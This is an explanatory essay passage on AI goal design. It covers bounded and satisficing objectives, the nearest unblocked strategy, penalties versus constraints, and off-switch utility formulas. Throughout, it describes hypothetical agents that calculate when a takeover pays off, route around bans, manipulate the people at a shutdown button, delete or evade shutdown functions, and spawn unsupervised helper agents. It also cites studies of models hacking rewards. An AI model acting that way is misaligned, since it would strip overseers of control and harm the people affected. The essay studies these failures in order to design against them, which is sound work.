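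A standing order, such as exactly ten million clips every year, looks less safe than a one-off order that ends at midnight. Next year's quota gives the agent a reason to keep running, to secure a supply of wire, and to stop anyone from switching it off. The one-off order gives it much less reason to do any of that. The standing order would plausibly limit excessive counting, because the agent would always have next year's production to lose. Turning the planet into counting equipment might provoke people to fight back, and even a small chance of losing that fight would outweigh the minute chance that thousands of recounts had missed an error.

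### Would taking over help?

People who think limits can work have a broader argument. A system that is given a working paperclip factory and asked for one clip may be clever enough to overpower humanity, but it has no obvious reason to, because the factory can already make the clip. Anyone who wants more clips can run the system again. Critics will find a loophole in the limited goal, and then another in the amended version, but each may be harder to exploit than the last. On this view, finding and fixing loopholes is like debugging, and the goal can become safe enough well before every loophole is closed.

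Whether taking over would help is something one can calculate. Let *p* be the chance that the agent meets its goal in the ordinary way, and *q* the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds. Let *f* be the chance that the goal is still met if the takeover fails. Assume that a successful takeover makes the goal certain. Then the attempt raises the agent's expected score if *q* + (1 − *q*)*f* is greater than *p*, or in other words if

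$$q \;>\; \frac{p-f}{1-f}$$

For the single clip, *p* might be 0.999. If people would respond to a failed takeover by shutting the agent down and scrapping its work, *f* is zero, and the agent should try only if it is more than 99.9% sure of winning. An agent whose score is the number of clips can make a million in the ordinary way, or 10<sup>30</sup> if it conquers everything. If it also gets nothing after a failure, it should try whenever its chance of winning is better than one in 10<sup>24</sup>. The bound takes very little text to add, and it makes a system much safer if people have a fair chance of stopping it.

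The gain shrinks if the order is big or slow. For a billion clips over ten years, with a 10% chance that somebody cancels the order halfway, *p* is at most 0.9, and a 91% chance of winning is enough to justify a takeover attempt. The gain can also disappear depending on what happens to the clip after a failed takeover, which nobody would think to ask about. If the clip is already in a drawer and nobody would bother to destroy it, *f* is 0.999, the same as *p*, and the right-hand side of the formula is zero. The agent then has nothing to lose by trying, and success would let it guard and inspect the clip forever. A deadline helps here, because a takeover takes time and the clip's fate after the deadline doesn't count.

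Bostrom's argument is about agents for which *q* is close to 1, and for those the bound offers hardly any protection. Some people have made a similar point to Gallow, that a superintelligence could acquire resources with so little downside that it would do so. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims that the downsides are small is claiming to know the agent's desires. That reply is fair if the desires are unknown. It doesn't help with an agent whose whole objective is stated, because we know that the only downside for it is a lower chance of clips.

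To model an agent whose desires are unknown, Gallow draws them at random from all possible desires and asks which choices they tend to favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave less up to chance, that preserve the agent's present desires, and that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or acquiring resources as such. Only the first bias matters for over-checking, and it is much too weak to support Bostrom's conclusion, because an agent can prefer to leave less to chance and still find that the drawbacks of doing so outweigh the benefit.

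### Good enough, but by what measure?

The remaining repair is to stop searching for the best plan. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* recommends it, citing the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people mostly accept a good enough answer and move on to the next problem instead of optimising. Simon called this satisficing, and a **satisficer** is an agent that accepts any option whose score, or expected score, reaches a set threshold.

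The "or" in that definition matters a lot. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2011) sets the threshold on the expected score. His example is an agent that scores one point per clip and has a target of 9. It meets this target once it is 90% sure of having made ten clips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then doesn't try to make more clips or obsessively recount the ones it has.

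A commenter on the post saw what had replaced it. An agent with a cap on its expected score would be just as content with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> clips. The expected number is ten, which is above the target, although the agent will almost certainly end up with no clips at all. The commenter's alternative is to cap the score of each outcome first and take the average afterwards:

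$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{clips}],\,9\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\text{clips},\,9)\big]$$

The formula on the right caps the value of any outcome at nine clips, so the gamble is worth 9 × 10<sup>−100</sup> and the agent turns it down.

| Option | Expected clips | Reaches the target of 9? | Expected score if each outcome counts for at most 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | Yes | 9 |
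| 90% chance of ten clips, otherwise none | 9 | Yes | 8.1 |
| 90% chance of 10<sup>30</sup> clips, otherwise none | 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> | Yes | 8.1 |
| 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> clips, otherwise none | 10 | Yes | 9 × 10<sup>−100</sup> |

An agent that maximises the last column has a bounded utility, and it starts recounting again. Nine clips with a 99.9% chance of being there score 8.991, and every check moves the score closer to 9. Capping the expected utility therefore stops the recounting but allows absurd gambles, while maximising the expectation of a capped utility prevents those gambles but brings back the recounting.

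A threshold on the probability avoids both faults. An agent using Bostrom's version, which accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success, refuses the gamble and has no reason to recount once it has reached 95%. This version is the closest of the three to what people mean by "good enough". But strengthening it is risky. When a commenter suggested that a satisficer might want to go on being satisfied, Armstrong replied that an agent forbidden to let its expected score fall below the threshold would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached it, so that no further information could lower its estimate.

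### Does a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong's main argument is that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximisers, because they can easily become maximisers. Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own program and has a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser of the same score and leave the strategy to the maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, so the expected score with a maximiser in charge is at least as high, unless others punish the agent specifically for being a maximiser. If rewriting itself is simple, that is the easier way to reach the threshold.

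In the comments, a user called BruceyB describes a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine clips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally has to accept the 9 because they meet her target, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she becomes a maximiser before the coin lands, she will turn down the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

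The example is contrived, as BruceyB says, and it depends on what kind of satisficer Sally is. If she counted every outcome as worth at most nine clips, 9 and 10 would be the same to her and she would gain nothing by changing. She might also avoid the rewrite by choosing the whole strategy "refuse the 9" in advance, instead of judging each move as it comes, as the original Sally does. Armstrong accepted this point and concluded from it that a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximiser. That is true in the game show, because only the best strategy reaches the target. But when several strategies reach it, as another commenter noted, the satisficer can still choose among them by whatever rule it used before.

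Another reader proposed an objective that scores 1 if the expected number of clips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this objective has a positive reason not to become a clip maximiser, since a clip maximiser would overshoot. Armstrong replied that the agent was just a maximiser with a bounded utility, and that the two of them were arguing about words. This reply concedes a good deal, because the worry was about agents that end up maximising clips, and this one wouldn't. But the objective still gives a score of 1 to the gamble on 10<sup>101</sup> clips, because the expected number is ten.

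Another suggestion was that a satisficer with many thresholds would be safer than one with a single threshold, because an agent that must provide enough clips, water, farmland and a few hundred other things would find it hard to do so while ruining the things nobody listed. Armstrong showed how to merge any such list into a single threshold. For scores *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> with targets *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub>, the agent takes the smaller of *U*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> − *N*<sub>2</sub> and requires its expected value to be above zero. A satisficer with many thresholds is therefore formally a satisficer with one, and his argument applies to it. A longer list still helps somewhat in practice because it leaves out less, but this benefit comes from the list, so a maximiser would get some of it too.

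So becoming a maximiser is one acceptable plan for a satisficer, and occasionally the only one. This is a weaker claim than the one in the post's title. A satisficer as Armstrong defines it doesn't prefer easy plans to hard ones, so it has no reason to rewrite itself just because that is easier, and no reason not to.

### The choice among good-enough plans

By 2015 Armstrong thought the real trouble with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined one that needs an expected score of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single clip. Pressing the button is enough, but the agent could also turn itself into a maximiser, of clips or of something unrelated, so long as the button still ends up pressed. It could send out a second agent to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All these plans meet the threshold. The definition doesn't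 require a satisficer to do the minimum, though we picture it that way, so a designer who wants that behaviour has to specify it.

The same thing happens with the cauldron. Say the broom accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Carrying buckets has a 96% chance, using the hose 99%, and diverting a river through the workshop 99.9%. A maximiser would choose the river because it scores highest. A satisficer is an improvement because it has no particular reason to choose the river, but it still might, since all three plans pass. Whether the workshop floods then depends on the rule for choosing among acceptable plans.

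In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter asked what a satisficer does when it has two ways of meeting its goal, and suggested that a good enough method of choosing between them might make it safe. A reply pointed out that maximisers can have ties too. The response was that a maximiser seldom finds two plans with exactly equal scores, while ties are normal for a satisficer.

If a satisficer picks the highest-scoring of the acceptable plans, it is a maximiser. If it picks the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on the order in which it searches, which the designer may not know. The broom's search might start with buckets because they are familiar, or with rivers because they hold the most water.

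A mathematical result suggests that a random choice isn't neutral. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent controls him and assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in some order. Two of the six possible orders give death the highest value, so a maximiser chooses death under those two and survival under the other four.

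Alexander Turner had shown in 2021 that the same kind of counting works for a satisficer that picks at random among the endings that pass its threshold. The numbers are easy to check for Pac-Man:

| Threshold | Orders in which death is likelier than survival | Orders in which they are equally likely | Orders in which survival is likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (only the best ending passes) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
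| 3 (the best two pass) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0 (all three pass) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2/3 |

Lowering the agent's threshold does not change the last column. Two of the three endings require Pac-Man to stay alive, and averaged over the six orders, the agent steers towards one of those two two-thirds of the time.

The general theorem applies to retargetable decision rules, roughly those that can be redirected by rearranging what they value. It compares a small set of outcomes *A* with a larger set *B*. Suppose that every setting of the rule that favours *A* can be rearranged in *n* ways to favour *B* instead, and that all these rearranged settings are distinct. Then among the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* favour *B* for every one that favours *A*. If *B* contains the outcomes that an agent can reach only by staying in operation or gaining resources, most settings lead the agent to do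 those things. Maximisers meet the condition, and so do many rules that fall far short of maximising. A rule that always presses the same button doesn't, because changing its values has no effect on it.

The satisficer picks an outcome at random and then steers towards it, which leads to different behaviour than choosing actions at random. A Pac-Man who presses random buttons soon dies, before most of the game's endings come within reach. If he instead picks a random ending from the whole game and aims for it, he has to survive long enough to get there. Accepting any plan that works is like picking an ending, because a plan that works already deals with the obstacles on the way.

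How far this applies to an actual satisficer is open to dispute. "Most settings" means most rearrangements of an agent's values. Thorstad, criticising Turner's earlier theorem about maximisers, objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. People who ask for ten paperclips don't choose that request at random from all possible requests. Turner lists as one limitation that his results don't account for how people would specify an objective in practice.

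Thorstad also shows that the counting depends on how one divides the outcomes. He replaces the single state in which the agent is switched off with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep in various ways and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most settings send the agent there. This would mean that telling agents about Dreamland could make them safe, which is hard to believe. But if a sensible agent would treat these states as much the same as being switched off, the number of states is not good evidence about what it would do.

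This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The objection works differently against a satisficer that breaks ties at random, because that agent does draw from a list, and the make-up of the list sets the odds. If three of the thousand plans that pass the broom's threshold use buckets and the rest use rivers, the workshop floods 99.7% of the time. If Dreamland were on the list under a million names and passed the threshold, the agent would nearly always count sheep. For this kind of agent, Thorstad's example shows that whoever draws up the list has a lot of influence over the result. A quantilizer is designed to use that influence, by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions.

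Armstrong tried to define a limited satisficer within days of calling the ordinary kind undefined, and work on the problem has continued. *Satisficer*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, includes a 2024 series on "aspiration-based designs" by Jobst Heitzig, Simon Dima, Simon Fischer and one other co-author. They propose designs that aim for a target rather than, like a maximiser, for as much as possible.

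For the broom, the natural tie-break is to choose the plan that takes the least effort. This rule comes closest to the words Mickey left out, and it would seem to favour the buckets. But it also supplies the premise missing from Armstrong's original argument, because an agent that prefers easy plans has a reason to hand the job to a maximiser if building one is easy. A commenter on his post had raised much the same worry, writing that a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to construct a "minion" that gathers resources as fast as it can, and that the minion may continue unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied. If the rule counts only the broom's own work, this plan takes hardly any effort. For the broom to choose the buckets, the rule has to count the work of everything the broom sets in motion, including whatever is still running once the cauldron is full.

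## Forbidding bad methods one at a time

Numbers, deadlines and thresholds limit how much an agent does. Someone who has just watched an agent do something terrible usually wants to forbid that action, which is a more direct repair. Mickey would forbid flooding the workshop and, after seeing what the hose could do, he would forbid the hose too.

Yudkowsky objects that the agent's next choice tends to be a near copy of the one people have just forbidden. He calls this copy the **nearest unblocked strategy**. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the problem with a story in which programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy, as measured by the state of their brains. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When the programmers add computing power, new options come within its reach, and it starts planning to give people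 heroin. They catch the plan in time and add a 100-point penalty for administering heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs, and it plans research into one that isn't listed. When they extend the penalty to any drug that the system forces on people, it plans to build a separate machine to hand out the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily.

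After one more penalty, for persuading people to use drugs, the system goes back to the landladies' rubbish and all seems well. Then it becomes so capable that it can stop anyone from editing it, and it finds that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

### Four options and a penalty

Each round of the story has the same steps. In round *i* the system has an objective *U*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the best option it can find is *X*<sub>*i*</sub>, which the programmers dislike. They devise a penalty *P*<sub>*i*</sub> to exclude it, which gives a new objective:

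$$U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$$

The best available option under the new objective is acceptable, so the repair appears to have worked. Later the system becomes more capable and gains more options. The best option under *U*<sub>*i*+1</sub> is now *X*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, which is as similar to *X*<sub>*i*</sub> as possible without incurring the penalty. A test straight after the repair would have missed this, because the system had not yet found a way around the repair.

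Some made-up scores illustrate why the copies win. Suppose heroin scores 150, cocaine 148, a newly invented drug 140, and ordinary help around the house 10. The programmers want only the household help.

| What the programmers have added | Heroin | Cocaine | New drug | Ordinary help | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 148 | 140 | 10 | Heroin |
| A ban on heroin | banned | 148 | 140 | 10 | Cocaine |
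| Bans on heroin and cocaine | banned | banned | 140 | 10 | New drug |
| Bans on all three drugs | banned | banned | banned | 10 | Ordinary help |
| A penalty of 100 on each drug | 50 | 48 | 40 | 10 | Heroin |
| A penalty of 145 on each drug | 5 | 3 | −5 | 10 | Ordinary help |

The first two bans lower the system's score by 10 points out of 150 but don't help the people it is drugging. The third ban works until a fifth option becomes available. If altering people's brains scores 145, the system will do that next.

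The system in this example chooses drugs only because they score highest. The drugs score about the same because they act on the brain in about the same way, and ordinary help scores far less. If ordinary help had scored 149, a single ban on heroin would have been enough. The number of bans needed therefore depends on how many bad options score higher than the best acceptable one. For a goal like happiness, measured in the brain, there may be a great many.

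Arbital allows that the system might keep checking new kinds of plan with its users, without deceiving them, and let them correct its objective before it did anything disastrous. But then the checking would be keeping people safe, and the penalties would only be a record of the bad plans it had caught.

### A price or a limit

The programmers have put a penalty of 100 points on each drug, which covers every bad option, but the system still gives people heroin. A penalty only lowers an option's score, as it did for the broom's hose, and heroin still scores 50 points after the deduction.

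A large enough penalty has the same effect as a ban. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2017) shows this for an agent that tends to put off or abandon a long project. The designer can delete tempting detours from the plan or penalize the agent for taking them. If the penalty makes a detour seem not worth the final reward, the agent ignores it as if it had been deleted. In the drug example, any penalty above 140 makes heroin rank below ordinary help.

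The designer has to know how much the forbidden option is worth, though, and that can change. If the system later finds a way of giving heroin that scores 300, a penalty of 145 leaves 155 points, and heroin again scores highest without any loophole. A bounded utility prevents this if the penalty is larger than the highest possible score, because no method certain to incur it is then worth choosing. When a method only might incur the penalty, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to the probability. A scheme worth 140 points with a 5% chance of counting as drugging people loses only 7.25 points in expectation, so the penalty does little to discourage borderline methods.

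When the forbidden thing comes in degrees, there may be no right price. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, discuss developers who train neural networks by adding a requirement to the training score with a fixed weight. One of their examples amounts to a dial that turns from 0 to 90 degrees. The cost, which we want to keep low, is the cosine of the angle, and the harm is its sine. Suppose that the harm must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted setting is 30 degrees, where the harm is exactly 0.5 and the cost is 0.87. Now replace the limit with a penalty, and minimise the cost plus *c* times the harm:

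$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

If *c* is below 1, the best setting is 90 degrees, with twice the permitted harm. If *c* is above 1, the best setting is 0 degrees, where there is no harm but the cost is highest. If *c* is exactly 1, the two ends are equally good. No value of *c* makes 30 degrees the best setting, because this mixture of cost and harm is always worse in the middle of the dial than at one of its ends.

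Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, a developer who wanted a network to use no more than half of its parameters needed seven complete runs to find a weight that worked. Ramirez and colleagues also object that a weight is easy to relax without drawing attention, because lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning, while raising a limit on unsafe answers from zero to one in a thousand is a visible change of policy. They accept penalties for things that people are willing to trade off, and they concede that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

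A constraint is therefore a better way to express a firm requirement than a penalty is, but it doesn't stop an agent from going right up to the limit. In the dial example, the best permitted setting is exactly at the limit.

It also matters whether the rule is part of the objective or a filter placed over it. In *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines a system with the goal of curing cancer and an external rule against killing anybody. If it follows the rule, it has a 50% chance of finding a cure within five years, but it could end cancer today by deleting the rule and launching the world's nuclear weapons. If the programmers forbid it to reprogram itself, it can install a copy that lacks the rule on another computer. By contrast, a system whose objective itself penalizes deaths has a reason to keep the penalty, because it would judge any change by its present objective,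 under which the resulting deaths count against deleting it. But the penalty has to cover deaths however they are caused. In the happiness story, the penalty covered only heroin that the AI system administered itself, so the system could avoid it by using a second machine.

### Where a ban is enough

Arbital's argument needs three conditions, and a ban can work perfectly well where one of them is missing.

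Blocking one method leads an agent to another only if the agent chooses actions by their consequences, or at least searches in a way that can find a substitute. A vending machine that looks up each button in a fixed table does neither, so if the owner deletes the entry for crisps, the machine won't substitute another salty snack.

The domain must also be rich, meaning that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant alternatives. Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain. If we want a program never to play in the centre, one short rule is enough, because no other square is equivalent. The centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining square on two, and with only nine squares we can check this completely. A ban on heroin is different, because many other compounds can produce much the same effect.

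The remaining condition is that the people have not fully specified what they want. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of checkmate, so its programmer doesn't have to keep correcting which positions it aims for. A weak early program might still have kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for no good reason. If its programmer had forbidden that, the same flaw might well have led it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

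Even a game can be complex enough that a new rule creates new loopholes. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war-game tournament. The rules required each fleet to hold some of its tonnage back from the battle as fuel tenders, and they allowed ships to change places. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that fresh ships could replace damaged ones at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow the exchange. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

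Human values are complex, so short words in a ban often stand for long descriptions. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", which people use as a simple label even though it covers an irregular collection of molecules with no short chemical definition. "Make people happy, but not in some weird, worthless way" seems equally simple, but it would give little help to a system that didn't already know everything people count as worthless.

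### What happened when China banned a drug

Arbital also compares the problem to the way people sometimes obey the letter of a law but not its spirit. When a law forbids or penalises a profitable strategy, people often switch to a similar one that barely complies. Arbital calls this a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but people do search for substitutes in a rich domain. The results have been counted in the case of drugs.

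*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) examined drugs detected in the bodies of people who died in the UK between 2007 and 2022. Some were synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis and which manufacturers redesign to stay outside the law. China, a main source of these drugs, banned one called 5F-ADB in 2018. Detections of it fell from 50 that year to 5 in 2019, while detections of three related compounds that China had not yet banned rose from 4 to 49. The total for the four drugs was 54 in each year.

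In May 2021 China switched to banning whole families of synthetic cannabinoids by their chemical structure. Detections of the compounds it brought under control that year fell from 100 in 2021 to 10 in 2022. The laboratories also detected two compounds just outside the new wording, three times in total. One lacked the "tail" that the law describes, and the other had an unusual link between two parts of the molecule. According to *Synthesis, Analytical Characterization, and Human CB1 Receptor Binding Studies*, new links of this kind appeared after China's ban as an attempt to evade it. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* reports that unusual tails similarly appeared in Germany after it too defined the drugs by structure.

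The ban on a single compound was followed by a shift to closely related ones, while the ban on families was followed by a fall of nine-tenths, with a few evasions. That is a good result for the broader rule, at least over the year and a half that the data cover, but the data cannot show that either ban caused the changes. Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests, because the British, Chinese and international controls came too close together, and deaths are an indirect measure of what people were taking. They also warn that controls may be pushing people towards more harmful substances, which a count of synthetic cannabinoids alone would miss.

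### Why some problems resist patches

The happiness story is a case of **patch resistance**, since each ban only moves the problem elsewhere. Arbital's *Patch resistance* says that calling a problem patch-resistant is a warning about simple solutions and does not mean that the problem is unsolvable. The article traces most of the alleged cases to one of two sources.

An agent forbidden one bad method may turn to another for two reasons. The first is instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, for example, helps with almost any goal, so the agent still has a reason to do it after a patch blocks one way of doing so. The second is that the behaviour people want takes a great deal of information to describe, so whatever scores highest on a simple description will be something else. In Arbital's example, programmers refine their description of happiness from smiles to brain states, and then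 to events that naturally cause happiness, but the system still proposes to put everyone in a simulated world.

One way to tell the two sources apart is to imagine giving the agent a different goal. An agent that makes paperclips would have much the same reason to avoid being switched off as one that cures cancer, so correcting the description of a paperclip would not remove that reason. But only an agent trying to produce happiness has any use for giving people heroin, and that problem comes entirely from information about happiness that is missing from its goal.

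Problems that resist patching can sometimes be solved by a different kind of model. Early AI researchers tried to capture everyday reasoning with logical rules, such as that a ringing burglar alarm means a burglary. But an earthquake can also set off the alarm, so the rule needed an exception, and each new case brought more exceptions. A causal model instead represents burglaries and earthquakes as separate causes of the alarm. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on a given night, and either is certain to set off the alarm. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises to about 50%. If we then hear that there has been an earthquake, the chance drops back to one in a thousand. This follows from the structure of the model, so nobody has to write an exception for earthquakes.

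According to Arbital, human values probably lack a simple core. Different parts of mathematics are closely connected, so a system that can prove very hard theorems can probably do the easier things too, but a system that gets one human value right won't necessarily get the others right. Arbital suggests looking instead for safety properties that do have a simple core. Letting people switch a system off seems a promising candidate, since we can say what we want in a few words.

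### The off switch

Programmers might begin by writing a shutdown function into the system's code. In Arbital's hypothetical example, the system learns to modify itself and deletes the function, because it can achieve more if nobody can shut it down. The programmers then take away a million points if it deletes or obstructs the function, so it leaves the function alone and writes another one that restarts it after each shutdown. Next they apply the same penalty if it continues to operate after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent that carries on the work while it is off.

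Soares tried a less piecemeal approach with the broom in MIRI's talk. He made the score depend on a suspend button:

$$U'_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full and the button is off} \\ 1 & \text{if the broom is suspended and the button is on} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Even if the word "suspended" has no loopholes, the broom now has a reason to influence the button. If it has a 96% chance of filling the cauldron and can suspend itself with certainty, it scores 0.96 on average with the button off and 1 with the button on. It therefore gains by getting Mickey to press the button, perhaps by frightening him. If suspension were less reliable than filling the cauldron, the broom would gain by keeping him away from the button.

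His next proposal removes this incentive by adding a correction, θ, to the score whenever the button is on:

$$U_{\text{switch}} = \begin{cases} U_{\text{normal}} & \text{if the button is off} \\ U_{\text{suspend}} + \theta & \text{if the button is on} \end{cases}$$

$$\theta = \max \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}}] - \max \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}}]$$

Here *U*<sub>normal</sub> is 1 for a full cauldron, *U*<sub>suspend</sub> is 1 for a suspended broom, and θ is the best expected score under the first minus the best expected score under the second. With the numbers above, θ is 0.96 − 1 = −0.04. The broom now expects a score of 0.96 whether the button is on or off, so it gains nothing by frightening Mickey or keeping him away.

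MIRI wanted a solution to meet three requirements. The operator should be able to switch between the objectives, the system should have no incentive to control which one is active, and it should have an incentive to keep its normal work from accidentally damaging the switch. The formula with θ fails the last requirement because it makes the broom act as if nobody would ever press the button.

Suppose the button's cable lies across the shortest path to the well, and walking round it would lower the chance of a full cauldron from 96% to 95.9%. If the broom tramples the cable, no signal from the button can reach it, so it carries on and expects 0.96 whatever Mickey does. If it walks round, it expects 0.959 when Mickey leaves the button alone and 0.96 when he presses it. Trampling is therefore better unless Mickey is certain to press. The system would also approve a software update that deleted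 all mention of the button as useless code, or build helpers that ignored the button.

In 2017 Soares said that nobody had found a way to meet all three requirements at once. He also argued that people shouldn't run a program that would try to resist shutdown, even if they were sure the resistance would fail. The formulas are a much better approach to the off switch than a series of million-point penalties, because they remove the motive for one kind of interference without listing its methods. But they also show that "let us switch you off" involves several requirements, and that a formula can meet some while violating others.

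### Curing cancer without causing a death

Narrow bans leave similar methods open, so a designer might write a very broad ban instead. The designer could forbid causing any death at all, rather than forbidding particular ways of killing people. Supporters of such a rule point out that it would exclude many plans without naming them. For example, it would exclude a plan to imprison seven billion people, because a system would be very unlikely to do that without a single fatal accident.

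The added constraint also excludes things that people want. *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of the order "cure cancer without causing any humans to die" and a cure that saves a million lives. One of those million people will no doubt go on to murder somebody. The victim would have lived if the murderer had died of cancer, so the cure caused a death and the order forbids the cure. A human judge would dismiss this reasoning by using common sense that the order doesn't contain.

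More ordinary cases cause the same difficulty. Suppose a cancer drug has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each patient. If ten million people take it, the chance of at least one death is 99.995%. A rule against plans that will probably kill someone would therefore forbid a very safe medicine.

A designer might apply the rule to each action separately and forbid only actions with more than a 90% chance of killing someone. Each dose of the drug would then pass, but so would a plan with a thousand steps that each had a 5% chance of killing someone, and that plan would kill about fifty people. The designer could instead compare the deaths with the lives saved, but this would permit the system to kill a thousand people to save a million. To allow the medicine and forbid the killing, the rule has to distinguish a risk that a patient accepts from a death that the system inflicts. That requires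 concepts such as consent and responsibility, which counting deaths was supposed to make unnecessary.

Very large penalties can have the same effect as over-broad bans. Mickey's own scores gave the broom 1 point for a full cauldron and took away a million if someone got killed. Fetching water gains the broom at most 1 point, so if the trip has more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the broom's expected score is higher if it stays in the cupboard.

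*RLVP* (2026) reports a related failure in training AI agents with penalties for breaking checkable rules while working on a task. When the agents received only the penalties and no reward for finishing, they stopped completing tasks in every repetition of the experiment, because an agent that does nothing useful breaks no rules. The method in *RLVP* therefore keeps the reward for the result as the main incentive, and gives credit for compliance as well as penalties for violations. That suits rules that a program can check, but it doesn't help a designer word a rule about causing deaths.

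### Making the loophole cost more than the task

People who defend constraints reply that designers do not have to close every loophole, as long as the agent prefers the intended route to the loopholes that remain. A penalty of 145 on the three drugs leaves heroin available at a score of 5, but the system helps around the house instead because that scores 10. A plan to take over the world involves many steps that making paperclips does not, such as disabling armies, so designers can penalise those steps without hindering honest work.

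This is right about known methods, and it is a good reason not to treat every imaginable loophole as fatal. But a penalty affects only the options it covers. If the programmers penalise heroin and cocaine but have never heard of the new drug, the new drug still scores 140, whether the penalties on the other two are 145 points each or 145 million.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found something similar when they trained language models to score well in simulations of real legal rules. They multiplied the penalties in the scoring by factors of up to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even with the largest, the model rediscovered most of the loopholes that legislators had later closed. This is probably because a loophole avoids the conduct that the rules penalise, so increasing the penalty has little effect on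 it. The simulations used another language model to work out what each plan would achieve, so the result applies to a simplified version of the law.

A long list of bans helps less if the same harmful plans can get past all of them. If each of ten bans stopped half of the harmful plans that got past the others, fewer than one in a thousand would survive. But the same people usually write all ten, with the same idea of what could go wrong, so a plan they didn't foresee may pass the tenth ban as easily as the first. The most useful ban to add is therefore one that would still work if the thinking behind the others were mistaken.

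### Learning the rule behind the bans

Armstrong has suggested treating bans as examples to generalise from. In his illustration, a cleaning robot rushes about and breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and then a red one, and the owner forbids those too. The robot could look for what the bans have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break vases, instead of following three separate rules. Some generalising is necessary anyway, since even "don't break white vases" has to apply in every room and in any light. Armstrong hopes that a system with enough varied examples could work out prohibitions that nobody had given it, such as one against imprisoning small children.

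This would repair the happiness story if the system inferred the right objection from the bans. After bans on heroin, cocaine and the new drug, it might conclude that people object to drugs. It would then avoid a fourth drug but could still alter people's brains directly. If it instead concluded that people object to happiness that bypasses the rest of their lives, it would leave their brains alone too. All three bans fit both conclusions, so the result depends on what other information the system has and which kinds of explanation it favors.

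A preference for simple explanations helps with the vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with a list of colours. But a commenter on Armstrong's proposal pointed out that this preference can also hurt. If a person rewards the system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards is that they come from the button, and a system that accepts this may try to control the button or the person. Armstrong left open whether a manageable number of examples could teach most of the rules that people want without also teaching the system to manipulate its teachers. Arbital is more pessimistic, predicting that examples chosen by people would miss many of the ways a plan can be bad. The Chinese drug laws are slightly encouraging, because lawmakers had seen enough individual compounds to write a rule for whole families, and it covered most of the compounds that came next.

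### Whether anyone would build such a system

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of the argument but draws a different conclusion. In comments under Arbital's entry, he writes that a system built to maximise something, with improvised penalties for the bad solutions, "looks totally doomed", so he thinks it unlikely that anyone will build one. If people can't define what they want explicitly, they will have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He sees the nearest unblocked strategy as a good argument against one kind of design, and thinks a researcher who says it isn't a real problem may only mean that advanced systems won't be designed that way.

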